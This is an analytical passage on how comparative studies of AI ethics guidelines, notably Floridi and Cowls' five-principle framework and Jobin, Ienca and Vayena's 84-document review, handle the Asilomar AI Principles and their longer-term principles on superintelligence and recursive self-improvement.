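# The Asilomar AI Principles in comparative studies of AI ethics guidelines

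## What the Asilomar principles say and how guideline sets are compared

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements on how people should research, build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 that works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, published them in January 2017 after a conference at Asilomar in California. They are an early example of a guideline set, a published, non-binding document of principles for AI. Hundreds of others followed, and scholars began to compare them, almost always including the Asilomar list. The list is hard to compare with others because its last five principles deal with superintelligence, self-improving systems and threats to humanity's survival, which most guideline sets of the time left out and most scholars' categories did not cover.

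Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gathered 84 documents, 88% of which appeared after 2016. AlgorithmWatch's public list, the *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020), grew to 173 entries, most of them from Europe and the United States, but was closed to submissions in April 2024 for lack of funding. Schiff, Laas and colleagues (2022), in *Global AI Ethics Documents*, trace this wave of documents to rapid technical progress in the 2010s and the accompanying worries about jobs, surveillance and biased decisions. Schiff, Biddle and colleagues (2020), in *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?*, distinguish six motives for publishing them: real social responsibility, competitive advantage, internal planning, influence on outsiders (including heading off regulation), the wish to look responsible, and the wish to look like a leader. India's government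 was frank about the last motive. Its strategy paper lists the countries that had already published a strategy and concludes that "it is important for India to take the plunge." According to Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a second wave, of policy initiatives by governments and multilateral bodies, followed the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

### The 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were written. The organisers compiled a long list of views from published reports on AI's opportunities and threats and looked for overlap. They surveyed the attendees before the meeting and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups reworked the principles, added several, and in some cases wrote competing versions of the same one. In a final survey of everyone present, each of the 23 principles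 that were kept had the support of at least 90% of participants. These included longer-term principles, such as the one on superintelligence, as well as the one on privacy, but the survey covered only people who had chosen to attend the conference.

The institute's page is now dated 11 August 2017, but the principles were released earlier. On 31 January that year, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge described them as a major outcome of the conference (CSER, 2017).

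The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) fall under three headings:

- Research issues (principles 1 to 5) cover what AI research should aim for, what funders should pay for alongside it, how researchers should deal with policy-makers and with each other, and the danger that competing teams cut corners on safety.
- Ethics and values (6 to 18) is the long middle of the list, with safety, explanations for harm and for judicial decisions, designers' responsibility, human values, privacy, shared benefits, human control and the avoidance of an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.
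- Longer-term issues (19 to 23) concern how capable AI might become and how people should handle the most powerful systems and the gravest risks.

Some principles under the second heading, ethics and values, also address long-run concerns. Principle 10 calls for the goals of "highly autonomous AI systems" to match human values, and principle 17 deals with the power that comes with controlling "highly advanced" ones. A scholar who looked for long-run concerns only in the last five principles, under the third heading, would miss these.

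### Principles 19 to 23

The drafters left three terms in this group undefined. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. A chess program does not qualify, because it beats people only at chess. Superintelligence also exceeds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans across most cognitive tasks.

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves its own design, which makes it better at improving its design again. Each round starts from a more capable system, so the gains may come faster and faster. They may also dwindle if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

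An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed millions would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if societies recovered. A worldwide tyranny that could never be overthrown might count as existential even if nobody died in it.

Principle 19, "Capability Caution", states that because experts disagree, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities." Anyone who follows it declines to assume that AI will level off at human ability, below it, or at any other particular point. The title is easy to misread as advice to go slowly, but the principle concerns beliefs about AI and does not restrict what developers may build.

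Two signatories whose comments the Future of Life Institute published took it that way, though they drew opposite lessons. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle because scientists should not make unjustified assumptions, but he disliked its apparent implication that superhuman general AI was an immediate danger. He was more worried about job losses and about terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville compared AI safety to cryptography, where the default is to plan for the worst case, and proposed assuming that AI will become as capable as it possibly can. His proposal goes further than the principle, which leaves open whether AI's capabilities have an upper limit. Hibbard (2017) also goes further in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, reading principles 19 and 20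 as describing AI's "unlimited potential".

Under principle 20, "Importance", people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources" because it "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth". The word "could" is consistent with the agnosticism of principle 19.

Principle 21, "Risks", covers every risk from AI systems, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", and calls for efforts to plan for and reduce them "commensurate with their expected impact". If "expected impact" is read in the statistical sense, as probability multiplied by size, even an unlikely extinction deserves a very large effort, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 80 million. The principle gives no probabilities, so people who put the chance of extinction near zero could sign it and do little to prevent it.

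Principle 22, "Recursive Self-Improvement", is the most technical of the five. It requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems that "recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could lead to "rapidly increasing quality or quantity". This wording would also cover a system that copied itself rapidly without becoming more intelligent. The principle does not ban such systems or specify the measures.

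Principle 23, "Common Good", states that superintelligence should be developed only in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals" and "for the benefit of all ...". It leaves open whether anyone should build superintelligence at all. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 106,000 signatures, goes much further. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support for it.

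### How a mapping study works

A mapping study collects many guideline sets and compares their contents. Choosing the documents is hard because companies, ministries and campaign groups publish them on their own websites and no scholarly database indexes them. Researchers rely instead on other people's lists, search engines and the references in documents they have already found. For *Worldwide AI Ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024) began with two public collections, of 167 and 90 documents, removed duplicates and searched the web for more until they had 200. They limited that search to documents written in, or translated into, languages the team could read, so the sample partly reflects which languages they knew. Other studies also restrict which issuers they include, or leave out texts about a single industry.

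The next step is coding, in which someone reads each document and tags passages with labels. The labels can be developed during reading or come from a list drawn up beforehand. A prepared list keeps readers consistent, but they mostly find what is on it. Corrêa and colleagues gave their team a list based on earlier reviews and added to it later. In the 2020 project of Schiff and colleagues, two coders checked each document for about 25 ethics topics so that the results would not depend on one person's judgement.

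A comparison's results also depend on how much of each document the coder reads. Principle titles are quick to code but can be a poor guide to content. Of the five longer-term principles, only "Recursive Self-Improvement" has a title that makes its subject clear. "Importance", "Risks" and "Common Good" are general enough to appear in any company's code of conduct.

Coding produces too many labels to print, so researchers group labels that seem close in meaning, name each group, and often merge the groups again. Jobin's group reduced 3,457 labels to eleven ethical principles this way. Corrêa and colleagues combined similar principles by lengthening the category's name, as in "Diversity/Inclusion/Pluralism/Accessibility". They added a new category only when a principle appeared more than ten times and would not fit an existing category without redefining that category. Under such a rule, a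 subject that nine documents discuss at length does not get its own category.

Finally, the researchers usually count how many documents mention each theme. A set of guidelines with half a sentence on privacy therefore adds one to the privacy total, the same as a set with a whole chapter on it.

To see what can be lost, suppose a company's guidelines included this sentence: "We will encrypt customer data, test every model before release, and never build a system that could redesign itself and escape human control, because such a system might end human civilisation." A careful coder would tag four things in it.

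| Words in the passage | First label | Category after merging |
|---|---|---|
| encrypt customer data | data security | safety and security |
| test every model before release | pre-release testing | safety and security |
| redesign itself and escape human control | self-improving AI | safety and security |
| end human civilisation | human extinction | safety and security |

In the final count, the company adds one to "safety and security", and so does a second company whose only statement on the subject is a promise to encrypt data. The published table then shows both companies agreeing on safety, and readers can't tell from it that one of them wrote about human extinction. A hasty reader might even conclude that neither did, since the table has no row for extinction.

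None of these steps was a mistake, since extinction is a safety matter and a table with a thousand rows would be useless. Most merging loses little information, because few readers need "fairness" and "equity" kept apart. Much more is lost when a rare subject is merged into a common category, because it barely changes that category's total and its own total is never reported. Researchers can reduce this loss by printing the labels that went into each category, or by publishing the coded passages so that others can sort them differently.

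### Kinds of comparison

Schiff and colleagues tabulate twelve comparative studies and note that most attention has gone to shared themes, while the discussion of neglected topics is "relatively underdeveloped". The studies use quite different methods, and the results for a subject like superintelligence vary with the method.

Some scholars synthesise a few prominent documents into a short framework. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) synthesises six documents into five principles. The framework is meant to cover everything, so an unusual principle must go under one of its headings. The wide hand-coded reviews, such as those by Jobin's and Corrêa's groups, include dozens or hundreds of documents and depend most heavily on merging principles.

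Researchers can also compare guidelines using a checklist. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), Hagendorff made a table with issues as rows and guidelines as columns, and put a cross wherever a guideline mentioned an issue. Eight guidelines mentioned public education about AI and its risks, and four mentioned the certification of AI products. The table also shows which guidelines omit an issue, even one that hardly any of them mention, provided the author thought to list it.

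*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compares guidelines by keyword count, using a computer to search 27 sets for words belonging to ten topics. The search is quick and anyone can repeat it, but, as Zeng, Lu and Huangfu point out, the same word can mean different things. In the Asilomar list, "race" means competition between research teams or armies, while in the principles of UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions, it appears alongside gender and sexual orientation. "Self-improvement" is a possible danger from AI systems in the Asilomar list, but a duty of researchers in the guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. A keyword count can therefore hide the difference between two subjects that share a word, just as merging them under one label does.

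The remaining approaches involve little or no counting. Side-by-side readings follow the arguments of a few texts closely. For example, a study by Cath and others, listed in Schiff and colleagues' table, compares three government strategies. Works of critical argument examine the documents' assumptions. Greene, Hoffmann and Stark read seven ethics statements this way and found, among other things, a shared assumption that AI progress is inevitable and a tendency to make designers responsible for its ethics.

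## The five-principle framework and its use of the Asilomar text

The principles of beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability came out of AI4People, a European forum that began work in February 2018 to agree on what a "good AI society" would need. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, chaired its scientific committee, and Josh Cowls was the rapporteur. *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework* (Cowls and Floridi, 2018) set out a first version in June 2018. That November, *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), co-authored with the rest of the committee, added twenty policy recommendations. The forum issued nearly the same text as a white paper, and in 2019 Floridi and Cowls published the principles again without the recommendations. Every version lists the Asilomar principles first among the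 documents compared and draws more material from them than from any other document.

### Six documents and 47 principles

Floridi and Cowls worried that the growing number of guideline sets would be wastefully repetitive if they agreed with one another, and would confuse lawmakers and companies if they disagreed. In the worst case, there would be a "market for principles" in which organisations chose the ones that suited them. A short common list would help, provided that the documents agreed closely enough to have one.

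They chose documents that were no more than three years old, dealt with AI's effect on society as a whole rather than on a single industry, and came from authoritative "multi-stakeholder" organisations of at least national scope. The last criterion excludes companies' own codes, but it can be interpreted broadly. A House of Lords committee, for example, consists of legislators and counts as multi-stakeholder mainly because it took evidence from many sides. Cowls and Floridi had described all their sources in roughly this way in June.

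Six documents made the cut. The authors give a total of 47 principles without a breakdown, but the documents themselves supply one:

| Document | Date | Principles compared |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles | January 2017 | 18 (of 23) |
| Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI | November 2017 | 7 |
| *Ethically Aligned Design*, second version, from the engineers' association IEEE | December 2017 | 5 |
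| Statement of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), which advises the European Commission | March 2018 | 9 |
| Report of the House of Lords committee on AI | April 2018 | 5 |
| Tenets of the Partnership on AI, a body of companies, academics and campaign groups | cited as of 2018 | 3 (of 8) |

The June version covered only the first five documents and counted 44 principles, so the other three of the 47 must come from the Partnership on AI, which joined the sample later.

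The Asilomar list contributes 18 of the 47 principles (38%), twice as many as the next longest list. Its five longer-term principles alone match the number in the entire House of Lords code. The list's length gave it no extra weight in the results, because the authors recorded which documents contain a theme rather than counting individual principles. However, more than a third of the evidence for any claim about "the 47 principles" comes from one conference.

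Floridi and Cowls include 18 of the 23 Asilomar principles in their comparison. In a footnote, they call Asilomar the largest of the six sets, "with arguably the broadest scope", but exclude its five research issues as practicalities of AI development within academia and industry. That description fits principle 3, on exchanges between researchers and policy-makers, and principle 4, on a cooperative research culture, but it suits the others less well. Principle 1 sets researchers the goal of creating "beneficial intelligence", which is about as plain a statement of beneficence as the list contains, and principle 5 is a rule against cutting corners on safety. In the same footnote, they exclude five of the Partnership on AI's eight tenets because they regard only the first, sixth and seventh as wider principles. In total, the comparison leaves out ten of the 57 principles in the six documents.

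### Four principles from medicine and a fifth for AI

Floridi and Cowls compared the documents with four principles from medical ethics to show how far the documents agreed. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out these principles in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard textbook of the field. If a doctor has a promising but risky drug, beneficence, the duty to help the patient, is a reason to use it, while non-maleficence, the duty to avoid harm, is a reason to hold back. Autonomy is the patient's right to accept or refuse the treatment. Justice concerns the fair distribution of treatment, for example when a hospital has ten doses for thirty patients. Beneficence and non-maleficence are separate duties because a doctor can avoid harming patients without helping them, and Floridi and Cowls keep them separate for AI as well.

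They justify borrowing from medicine in a single sentence. They write that bioethics is the branch of applied ethics that most closely resembles the ethics of digital technology, because both deal with new kinds of agents, "patients" (in the philosophical sense of those affected by an action) and environments. This choice fixed four of the five categories before anyone sorted a principle into them. Beauchamp and Childress wrote for people who treat patients, so they had no reason to address technology that might redesign itself.

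The argument for a fifth principle starts from a puzzle about justice. Floridi and colleagues noticed that the documents describe the relation between people and AI differently. In the Asilomar list, AI technologies should benefit people. In the Montreal Declaration, the *development* of AI should promote justice, so the duty seems to fall on the developers. The House of Lords committee wanted people to flourish "alongside" AI. These differences leave it unclear whether people are, in medical terms, the patients who receive the treatment or the doctors who prescribe it.

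They answer that it depends on who "we" are. A small fraction of humanity designs systems that change the lives of nearly everyone else, and often only experts can understand how these systems work. The people affected therefore need to understand how a system works and to know who is responsible for the way it works. The framework's term for these two needs together is "explicability". In 2019 the authors added that the system must be understandable both to lay people, such as patients and customers, and to experts, such as engineers.

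They also argue that the other four principles depend on it. Nobody can tell whether a system does good or harm without some understanding of what it does. People can't sensibly decide whether to hand a decision to a machine unless they know how it would act in their place. When something goes badly wrong, justice requires that someone can be held accountable.

All four of the other principles depend on explicability, which is a decent answer to the possible objection that autonomy already covers it. In medicine, a duty to explain does follow from autonomy, because patients must understand an operation to consent to it, but informed consent would account for only one of the four principles. The other argument for a fifth principle is that all six documents refer in some way to understanding AI's decisions and holding someone to account for them. That is good evidence for adding explicability,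 though by the same standard no subject that few documents mention could have its own category.

### What the framework takes from the Asilomar list

Under beneficence, Floridi and Cowls pair the Asilomar principles with the House of Lords report because both use the phrase "common good". The Lords wanted people to develop AI in general "for the common good and the benefit of humanity". In the Asilomar list, however, "Common Good" is the title of principle 23, which applies only to superintelligence. Someone can accept only principle 23 and build an ordinary chatbot for profit, or agree with the Lords while believing that superintelligence is a fantasy. The word "superintelligence" does not appear in the framework, so its readers have no way of noticing the difference.

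The authors' definition of AI does not explain the omission. They treat AI as a "reservoir of smart agency on tap", meaning systems that do what would otherwise take human intelligence, and they consider this general enough for all six documents. They add that the idea that this makes a machine intelligent or thinking "smacks of superstition", which fits Floridi's impatience elsewhere with talk of superintelligence. But their definition depends on results, so it also covers a system that outperforms people at nearly everything, whether or not it thinks.

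Most of the Asilomar material is under non-maleficence. The main concern there is privacy, which five of the six sets list as a principle. The authors also discuss other kinds of "misuse" and report that the Asilomar principles include warnings about an AI arms race and recursive self-improvement. But Principle 18 covers only an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

Recursive self-improvement is an odd example of misuse, because Floridi and colleagues reserve "misuse" for deliberate harm and call accidental harm "overuse". If a well-intentioned laboratory lost control of a self-improving system, the harm would be accidental, yet principle 22 requires strict controls for this kind of case. Floridi and colleagues partly recognize the difficulty. They remark that the documents leave it unclear whether people should guard against Frankenstein or his monster, meaning the developers or the technology,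 and they conclude that non-maleficence should cover harm from both.

The same passage is headed "Privacy, Security and 'Capability Caution'", and the last term is the title of principle 19. Both 2018 papers explain it as the need for "caution" around "upper limits on future AI capabilities". Both quoted fragments come from the Asilomar list, but the papers omit the word "assumptions", which stands between them there. This omission encourages readers to misread principle 19 as a brake on development. Floridi and Cowls (2019) kept the heading but cut the explanation, so the passage itself never mentions capability caution. Chapter 4 of Floridi's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) presents the framework again, with headings that follow the 2019 article almost word for word and include "capability caution".

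Autonomy is the only category in which the paper quotes an Asilomar principle at length. Principle 16 is that "humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". From this and similar statements in three other documents, the paper derives what it calls meta-autonomy, the idea that people may hand decisions to machines but should keep the power to decide which ones, and to take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. People who worry about advanced AI have long had a similar concern, whether a very capable system would let anyone take a decision back, but the paper does not pursue it.

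Under justice, the paper cites the titles of Asilomar principles 14 and 15, "Shared Benefit" and "Shared Prosperity". Principle 14 says that AI technologies "should benefit and empower as many people as possible". The Partnership on AI's first tenet uses nearly the same phrase, but the paper places that tenet under beneficence. Both placements are defensible, since a benefit that reaches many people is both a good and a matter of fair distribution.

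The framework's evidence for explicability in the Asilomar text is the word "transparency", which appears in the titles of principles 7 and 8. Under principle 7, people should be able to find out why a system caused harm. Principle 8 concerns systems that take part in judicial decisions. Neither principle requires anyone to explain an ordinary decision that went as intended, such as one about a loan. Hibbard evidently thought the list was incomplete, since his 2017 essay called for it to include transparency about purpose and means.

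The 2019 article includes the wording of only one Asilomar principle, principle 16. Everything else it takes from the Asilomar text comes from the principles' titles or close paraphrases of them. The title "Shared Prosperity" is an adequate summary of its principle, but the titles of two longer-term principles, "Common Good" and "Capability Caution", are misleading.

The article ends with a table of documents and principles in which the Asilomar list has marks for all five principles, as do the Montreal, EGE and House of Lords texts. The IEEE document lacks two marks and the Partnership on AI document lacks one, so 27 of the 30 cells are marked. But the table doesn't show what is unusual about the Asilomar list, because the row would still be full if the drafters had stopped after principle 18, provided that "Shared Benefit" counted as beneficence, as the Partnership's version did.

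### Sorting all 18 principles

The authors name only some of the 18 Asilomar principles and do not say where the rest belong, so the following table is a reconstruction. It uses the authors' own placements where they gave them. Each remaining principle is placed where they put something similar from another document or, if there was nothing similar, by guesswork.

| Asilomar principle | Category | Reason | Fit |
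|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Safety | Non-maleficence | The Partnership's "secure constraints" went there | Good |
| 7 Failure Transparency | Explicability | Authors' placement | Good |
| 8 Judicial Transparency | Explicability | Authors' placement | Good |
| 9 Responsibility | Non-maleficence | Montreal's and the EGE's responsibility went there in 2018 | Explicability equally plausible |
| 10 Value Alignment | Autonomy | Guess: people should set the goals | Beneficence or non-maleficence also plausible |
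| 11 Human Values | Beneficence | The EGE's "human dignity" went there | Autonomy or justice also plausible |
| 12 Personal Privacy | Non-maleficence | Authors' placement | Good |
| 13 Liberty and Privacy | Non-maleficence | Authors' placement of privacy | Good |
| 14 Shared Benefit | Justice | Authors' placement | Beneficence equally plausible |
| 15 Shared Prosperity | Justice | Authors' placement | Good |
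| 16 Human Control | Autonomy | Authors' placement | Good |
| 17 Non-subversion | Justice | Damage to "existing social structures" went there in 2018 | Non-maleficence also plausible |
| 18 AI Arms Race | Non-maleficence | Authors' placement | Good |
| 19 Capability Caution | Non-maleficence | Authors' placement | Poor |
| 20 Importance | Non-maleficence | Guess | Poor |
| 21 Risks | Non-maleficence | Guess from its subject | Partial |
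| 22 Recursive Self-Improvement | Non-maleficence | Authors' placement | Good |
| 23 Common Good | Beneficence | Authors' placement | Poor |

Half of the 18 principles fall under non-maleficence, including four of the five longer-term principles. The category also covers data privacy. The paper's discussion omits seven principles: Safety, Responsibility, Value Alignment, Human Values, Non-subversion, Importance and Risks. Risks is the only principle in the Asilomar list that contains the words "existential risks".

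The ratings in the final column are judgements, and another reader would change some of them, but the pattern would probably hold. All four of the doubtful fits are longer-term principles. Several of the ethics-and-values principles could go in more than one category, but each fits at least one well.

Capability Caution (principle 19) is the clearest misfit under non-maleficence, because it is a rule about what to believe. An engineer who is certain that AI will never surpass human beings breaks it, even if she honours non-maleficence by testing every product carefully. Someone could also follow principle 19 by keeping an open mind about the future of AI, yet violate non-maleficence by selling software that leaks medical records.

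Principle 20, Importance, is hard to classify for a different reason. The profound change it refers to could be good, such as a world without disease, or bad, such as a ruined world. The principle is about how much attention the subject deserves, which none of the five categories covers. One could file it under both beneficence and non-maleficence, but it would not belong to either in particular.

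Principle 21, Risks, is plainly about harm, but it is broader than non-maleficence. In medicine, non-maleficence is mainly a duty not to cause harm oneself, whereas principle 21 also calls for planning against risks from AI systems, whoever builds them. A government that had never built an AI system would have a good deal to do under principle 21 and much less under "do no harm". Classifying the Common Good principle under beneficence keeps its reference to benefiting humanity but omits its reference to superintelligence.

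Recursive Self-Improvement is the exception among the five. Strict safety measures for a dangerous kind of system are a straightforward case of avoiding harm. The authors name the danger in every version but leave out the safety measures.

### Whether five principles capture all 47

The authors' claim of completeness changed between versions. In 2018 they argued that the five principles "capture the meaning of each" of the 44 principles, and then of the 47. The summary of the white paper from AI4People (2019) makes the stronger claim that each principle in each document is encapsulated by one of the five, with no exception for the ten that the authors had set aside. In 2019 Floridi and Cowls wrote that the five "capture every one of the 47 principles".

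They were also more cautious in 2019, conceding that the bioethics principles do not offer "a perfect translation", that people dispute what each principle means, and that the documents often use similar terms for different things. They warned that all six documents came from global initiatives or western liberal democracies, and that the framework would benefit from the views of other regions, particularly China.

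Whether the claim holds depends on what it means to capture a principle. If some connection with one of the five is enough, the claim is true, even for Capability Caution. People who assume that AI will soon stop improving may fail to prepare for harm, so a rule against the assumption helps to prevent harm. This is the best defence of the framework's placement of the principle, and the reasoning is sound. But by this standard, beneficence and non-maleficence would also capture nearly every other written rule, including those of a swimming pool, because nearly all rules are meant to do some good or prevent some harm.

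The 2018 wording, "capture the meaning", is a stronger claim. One could test it by giving someone the five definitions and asking what the original principles required. A thoughtful person would easily infer human control, and probably privacy and shared prosperity. It is hard to see how anyone could infer an agnostic attitude about the limits of AI, or special controls on systems that copy themselves, from "avoid harm". On this reading, the claim fails for the longer-term principles, which make up about a tenth of the 47. It may well be nearly right for the rest, but the failures all concern one subject.

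Nobody can check the sorting, either. Floridi and Cowls call their analysis "fine-grained" but do not say how they assigned principles to categories, or whether a second person repeated the exercise, as a second coder did in the 2020 project by Schiff's group. The two different treatments of "benefit and empower as many people as possible" suggest that a second reader would sometimes have disagreed.

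The authors did not intend the five principles to replace the documents. They describe the framework as an "architecture" within which others can develop laws, standards and practices for particular sectors and countries, so it can leave the details for later. A regulator could write rules for self-improving systems under non-maleficence as readily as rules for medical records. This defence is reasonable where drafters will remember the detail without help. Few people who write rules about AI and harm forget privacy, but in 2019 many might never have thought of recursive self-improvement, and the heading "non-maleficence" would not have reminded them of it.

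Critics have mostly focused on other issues. Brent Mittelstadt's well-known objection, that AI developers lack the professional duties that give such principles force in medicine, concerns whether the principles work, not whether they are complete. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, to a discussion of Floridi's 2023 book, describes four essays, on political space, the underuse of technology, fundamental rights, and AI as a historical phenomenon. None of them mainly criticizes the list of five. Two of the essays have authors who also co-wrote the 2018 article (Ugo Pagallo and Christoph Lütge), so the symposium was an unlikely place to criticize it.

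Stephen Downes objects more directly, though very briefly, in a comment beneath the blog post *MIT - unified framework of five principles in AI society* (2026). He calls the framework ambitious but flawed, because not everyone supports all of its elements (the "macro" level) and because people disagree over interpretation as soon as anyone defines those elements more precisely (the "micro" level).

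The first point does not address the claim about the 47 principles, which concerns six documents and not all of humanity. It does count against calling the framework "unified" in any larger sense. The second point is stronger, and the authors had already granted much of it when they wrote that the meaning of each principle is contested. The Asilomar case suggests a further problem. Besides being open to rival interpretations, "common good" stands for rules about different things in two of the documents.

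The post describes the five principles as more important than ever now that generative AI is moving towards AGI. However, the framework contains little about AGI, and readers concerned about it would learn more from the Asilomar principles that the framework incorporated.

### From the framework to the European Union and the OECD

The effect of Floridi and Cowls's synthesis on the reputation of the Asilomar list depended partly on how widely it was read. They write that the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI issued as a draft in December 2018 and in final form in April 2019, "largely adopted" their framework. They add that those guidelines influenced the 2019 recommendation on AI by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and that the recommendation reached 42 countries. Their table has extra rows for AI4People,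 the EU guidelines and the OECD text, each marked for all five principles.

Floridi and his co-author disclose their interest in this account. Floridi chaired AI4People and was a member of the EU expert group, so some influence is very likely, but the two are not neutral judges of its extent. The University of Oxford's *Defining A New Ethics for the Digital Age* gives a similar account. The university wrote it for the UK's national assessment of research, where departments earn credit for showing that their work had effects outside academia. It cites two pages of the EU guidelines that refer to Floridi, and says that the research reduced 47 principles to five and led to twenty recommendations to the Commission.

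The marks in the table are weak evidence of influence. Six documents from before the framework existed already had 27 of 30 possible marks between them, so one would expect a later text to have a full row whether or not its drafters had read Floridi and Cowls. The vocabulary is stronger evidence. "Explicability" is a rare word, and the expert group's final guidelines use it for one of their four principles, alongside respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, and fairness. Those guidelines no longer treat beneficence as a separate principle, so "largely adopted" seems about right for the EU text. Floridi and Cowls claim only an indirect influence on the OECD text, and they offer no evidence for it beyond the row of marks.

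Policy-makers who met the Asilomar list through this route would have learned that it favours the common good, privacy, human control, shared prosperity and transparency. The 2018 article also mentions recursive self-improvement but gives no guidance on it. None of the twenty recommendations to the Commission deals with self-improving systems or superintelligence. The closest ones propose assessing which tasks people should never delegate to AI, setting up a scheme with the insurance industry for "severe risks in AI-intensive sectors", and creating a new EU agency to evaluate and supervise AI products, modelled on the one that approves medicines.

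## The 2019 global landscape study and where it cites Asilomar

Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 documents, many more than the six that Floridi and Cowls compared. Working at ETH Zurich's Health Ethics and Policy Lab, they wanted to know whether companies, governments and other organisations were coming to agree about ethical AI, and where they differed. They released a preprint in 2019, and the journal Nature Machine Intelligence published a revised version that September.

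All six documents behind Floridi and Cowls's five-principle framework are among the 84 in the Zurich group's sample, and so is the 2018 AI4People article, which Vayena had co-written with Floridi and colleagues. But Floridi and Cowls wanted a short framework for others to use, whereas the Zurich group wanted to describe what organisations had published, including the disagreements.

### How the team found 84 documents

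The study is a scoping review, in which researchers search systematically for all documents of a certain type and chart their contents without grading their quality. It therefore gives a software company's blog post of principles the same weight as a parliamentary committee's report.

Jobin and colleagues began with four link collections, which are web pages that gather principles or policies. Of the 68 documents they found there, 30 met their criteria, and 27 remained after they removed duplicates. Next they searched Google for six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", in private-browsing mode so that their search history would not affect the results. They followed every link among the first 30 results for each phrase, including news articles that mentioned principles published elsewhere, and checked the rest up to the 200th more quickly. This added 28 documents. They then used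 citation chaining, searching the documents already found for references to others until they found nothing new, which added 17. They also added 12 recent documents by hand before they stopped on 23 April 2019.

To qualify, a document had to come from an organisation and be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, the languages the researchers spoke. It had to concern AI or a related subject such as algorithms or robots, and to recommend some course of action on ethical grounds. The researchers excluded laws, official standards, academic articles and anything by an individual author. The rule against individual authors would have excluded Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which open one of the link collections, Winfield's *A Round Up of Robotics and AI ethics* (2017). The sample does include the AI4People article, which is a little surprising because it appeared in a journal.

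The United States produced 21 of the documents and the United Kingdom 13. No African or South American country is represented except through international bodies. "The global south is missing in the landscape," Jobin told Science|Business in *Who should write the rules for AI?* (2019).

The 84 documents are also not all independent of one another. The AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, has three reports in the sample. The IEEE has two versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*, and Microsoft, IBM and Intel have two documents each. The AI4People article is a synthesis of six others in the sample, and the EU's guidelines drew on it in turn. Some of the agreement the study found is therefore between documents and the sources they were based on.

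### How the Asilomar list entered the sample

According to the preprint's supplement, the Asilomar principles were found through the link collections. The Future of Life Institute itself hosted two of the four collections, one on national and international AI strategies and one summarizing AI policy resources.

This probably made no difference to whether the Asilomar list was included, though it might look like a conflict of interest. The supplement does not record which of the four collections supplied the list, and judging by their titles, the institute's two pages dealt mainly with governments and policy. The team would almost certainly have found the list in the later steps anyway, because the AI4People article, for example, puts it first among its sources. If the institute's choices had an influence, it was more likely on which government strategies the team found.

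This is hard to check now. The Future of Life Institute still has a page about national strategies, but the address of the other collection leads to a later list, *AI Policy Resources* (2023). Jobin and colleagues concede that a search of this kind can't be repeated as exactly as a search of a scholarly database, and the changed address is one example.

The study's table of documents dates the Asilomar principles to 30 January 2017, a day before the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk wrote about them. It classes the issuer as "miscellaneous", a mixture of crowdsourcing and non-profit work. The classification is reasonable, since the institute organised the drafting and the participants voted, although "crowdsourced" is a generous description of a process open only to the guests of one conference.

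The same table lists the principles' target audience as "unspecified", as it does for documents from the French data protection authority and a dozen or so other issuers. By contrast, 24 documents are written for the issuer's own members or staff, as a company's code is. The label fits the Asilomar list well. Principle 23, for example, does not specify who should ensure that superintelligence benefits all humanity.

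### From 3,457 codes to eleven categories

One researcher tagged every relevant passage in the documents, which produced 3,457 codes. About a third of them (1,180) concerned ethical principles. The rest were about data, testing, regulation, the people involved and other practical matters. Two researchers then sorted the 1,180 codes into thirteen categories, guided by the literature of moral philosophy. They merged two of these categories into others that were close in meaning, which left eleven.

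Jobin and colleagues write in their limitations that two reviewers coded the documents independently. But in their more detailed account of the method, one person did the first round, so the later rounds depended on what that person had tagged. They also coded only parts of some documents, such as the section of the House of Lords report proposing an AI code and the "Action Points" in the AI4People article. For the Asilomar document, the table lists only "AI Principles", which presumably means all 23.

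| Category | Documents (of 84) | Share | Some of the codes merged into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% | explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% | non-discrimination, diversity, redress, access and distribution |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | 71% | security, safety, precaution, non-subversion |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
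| Privacy | 47 | 56% | personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 | 49% | well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% | consent, choice, liberty, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | 33% | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% | social security, cohesion |

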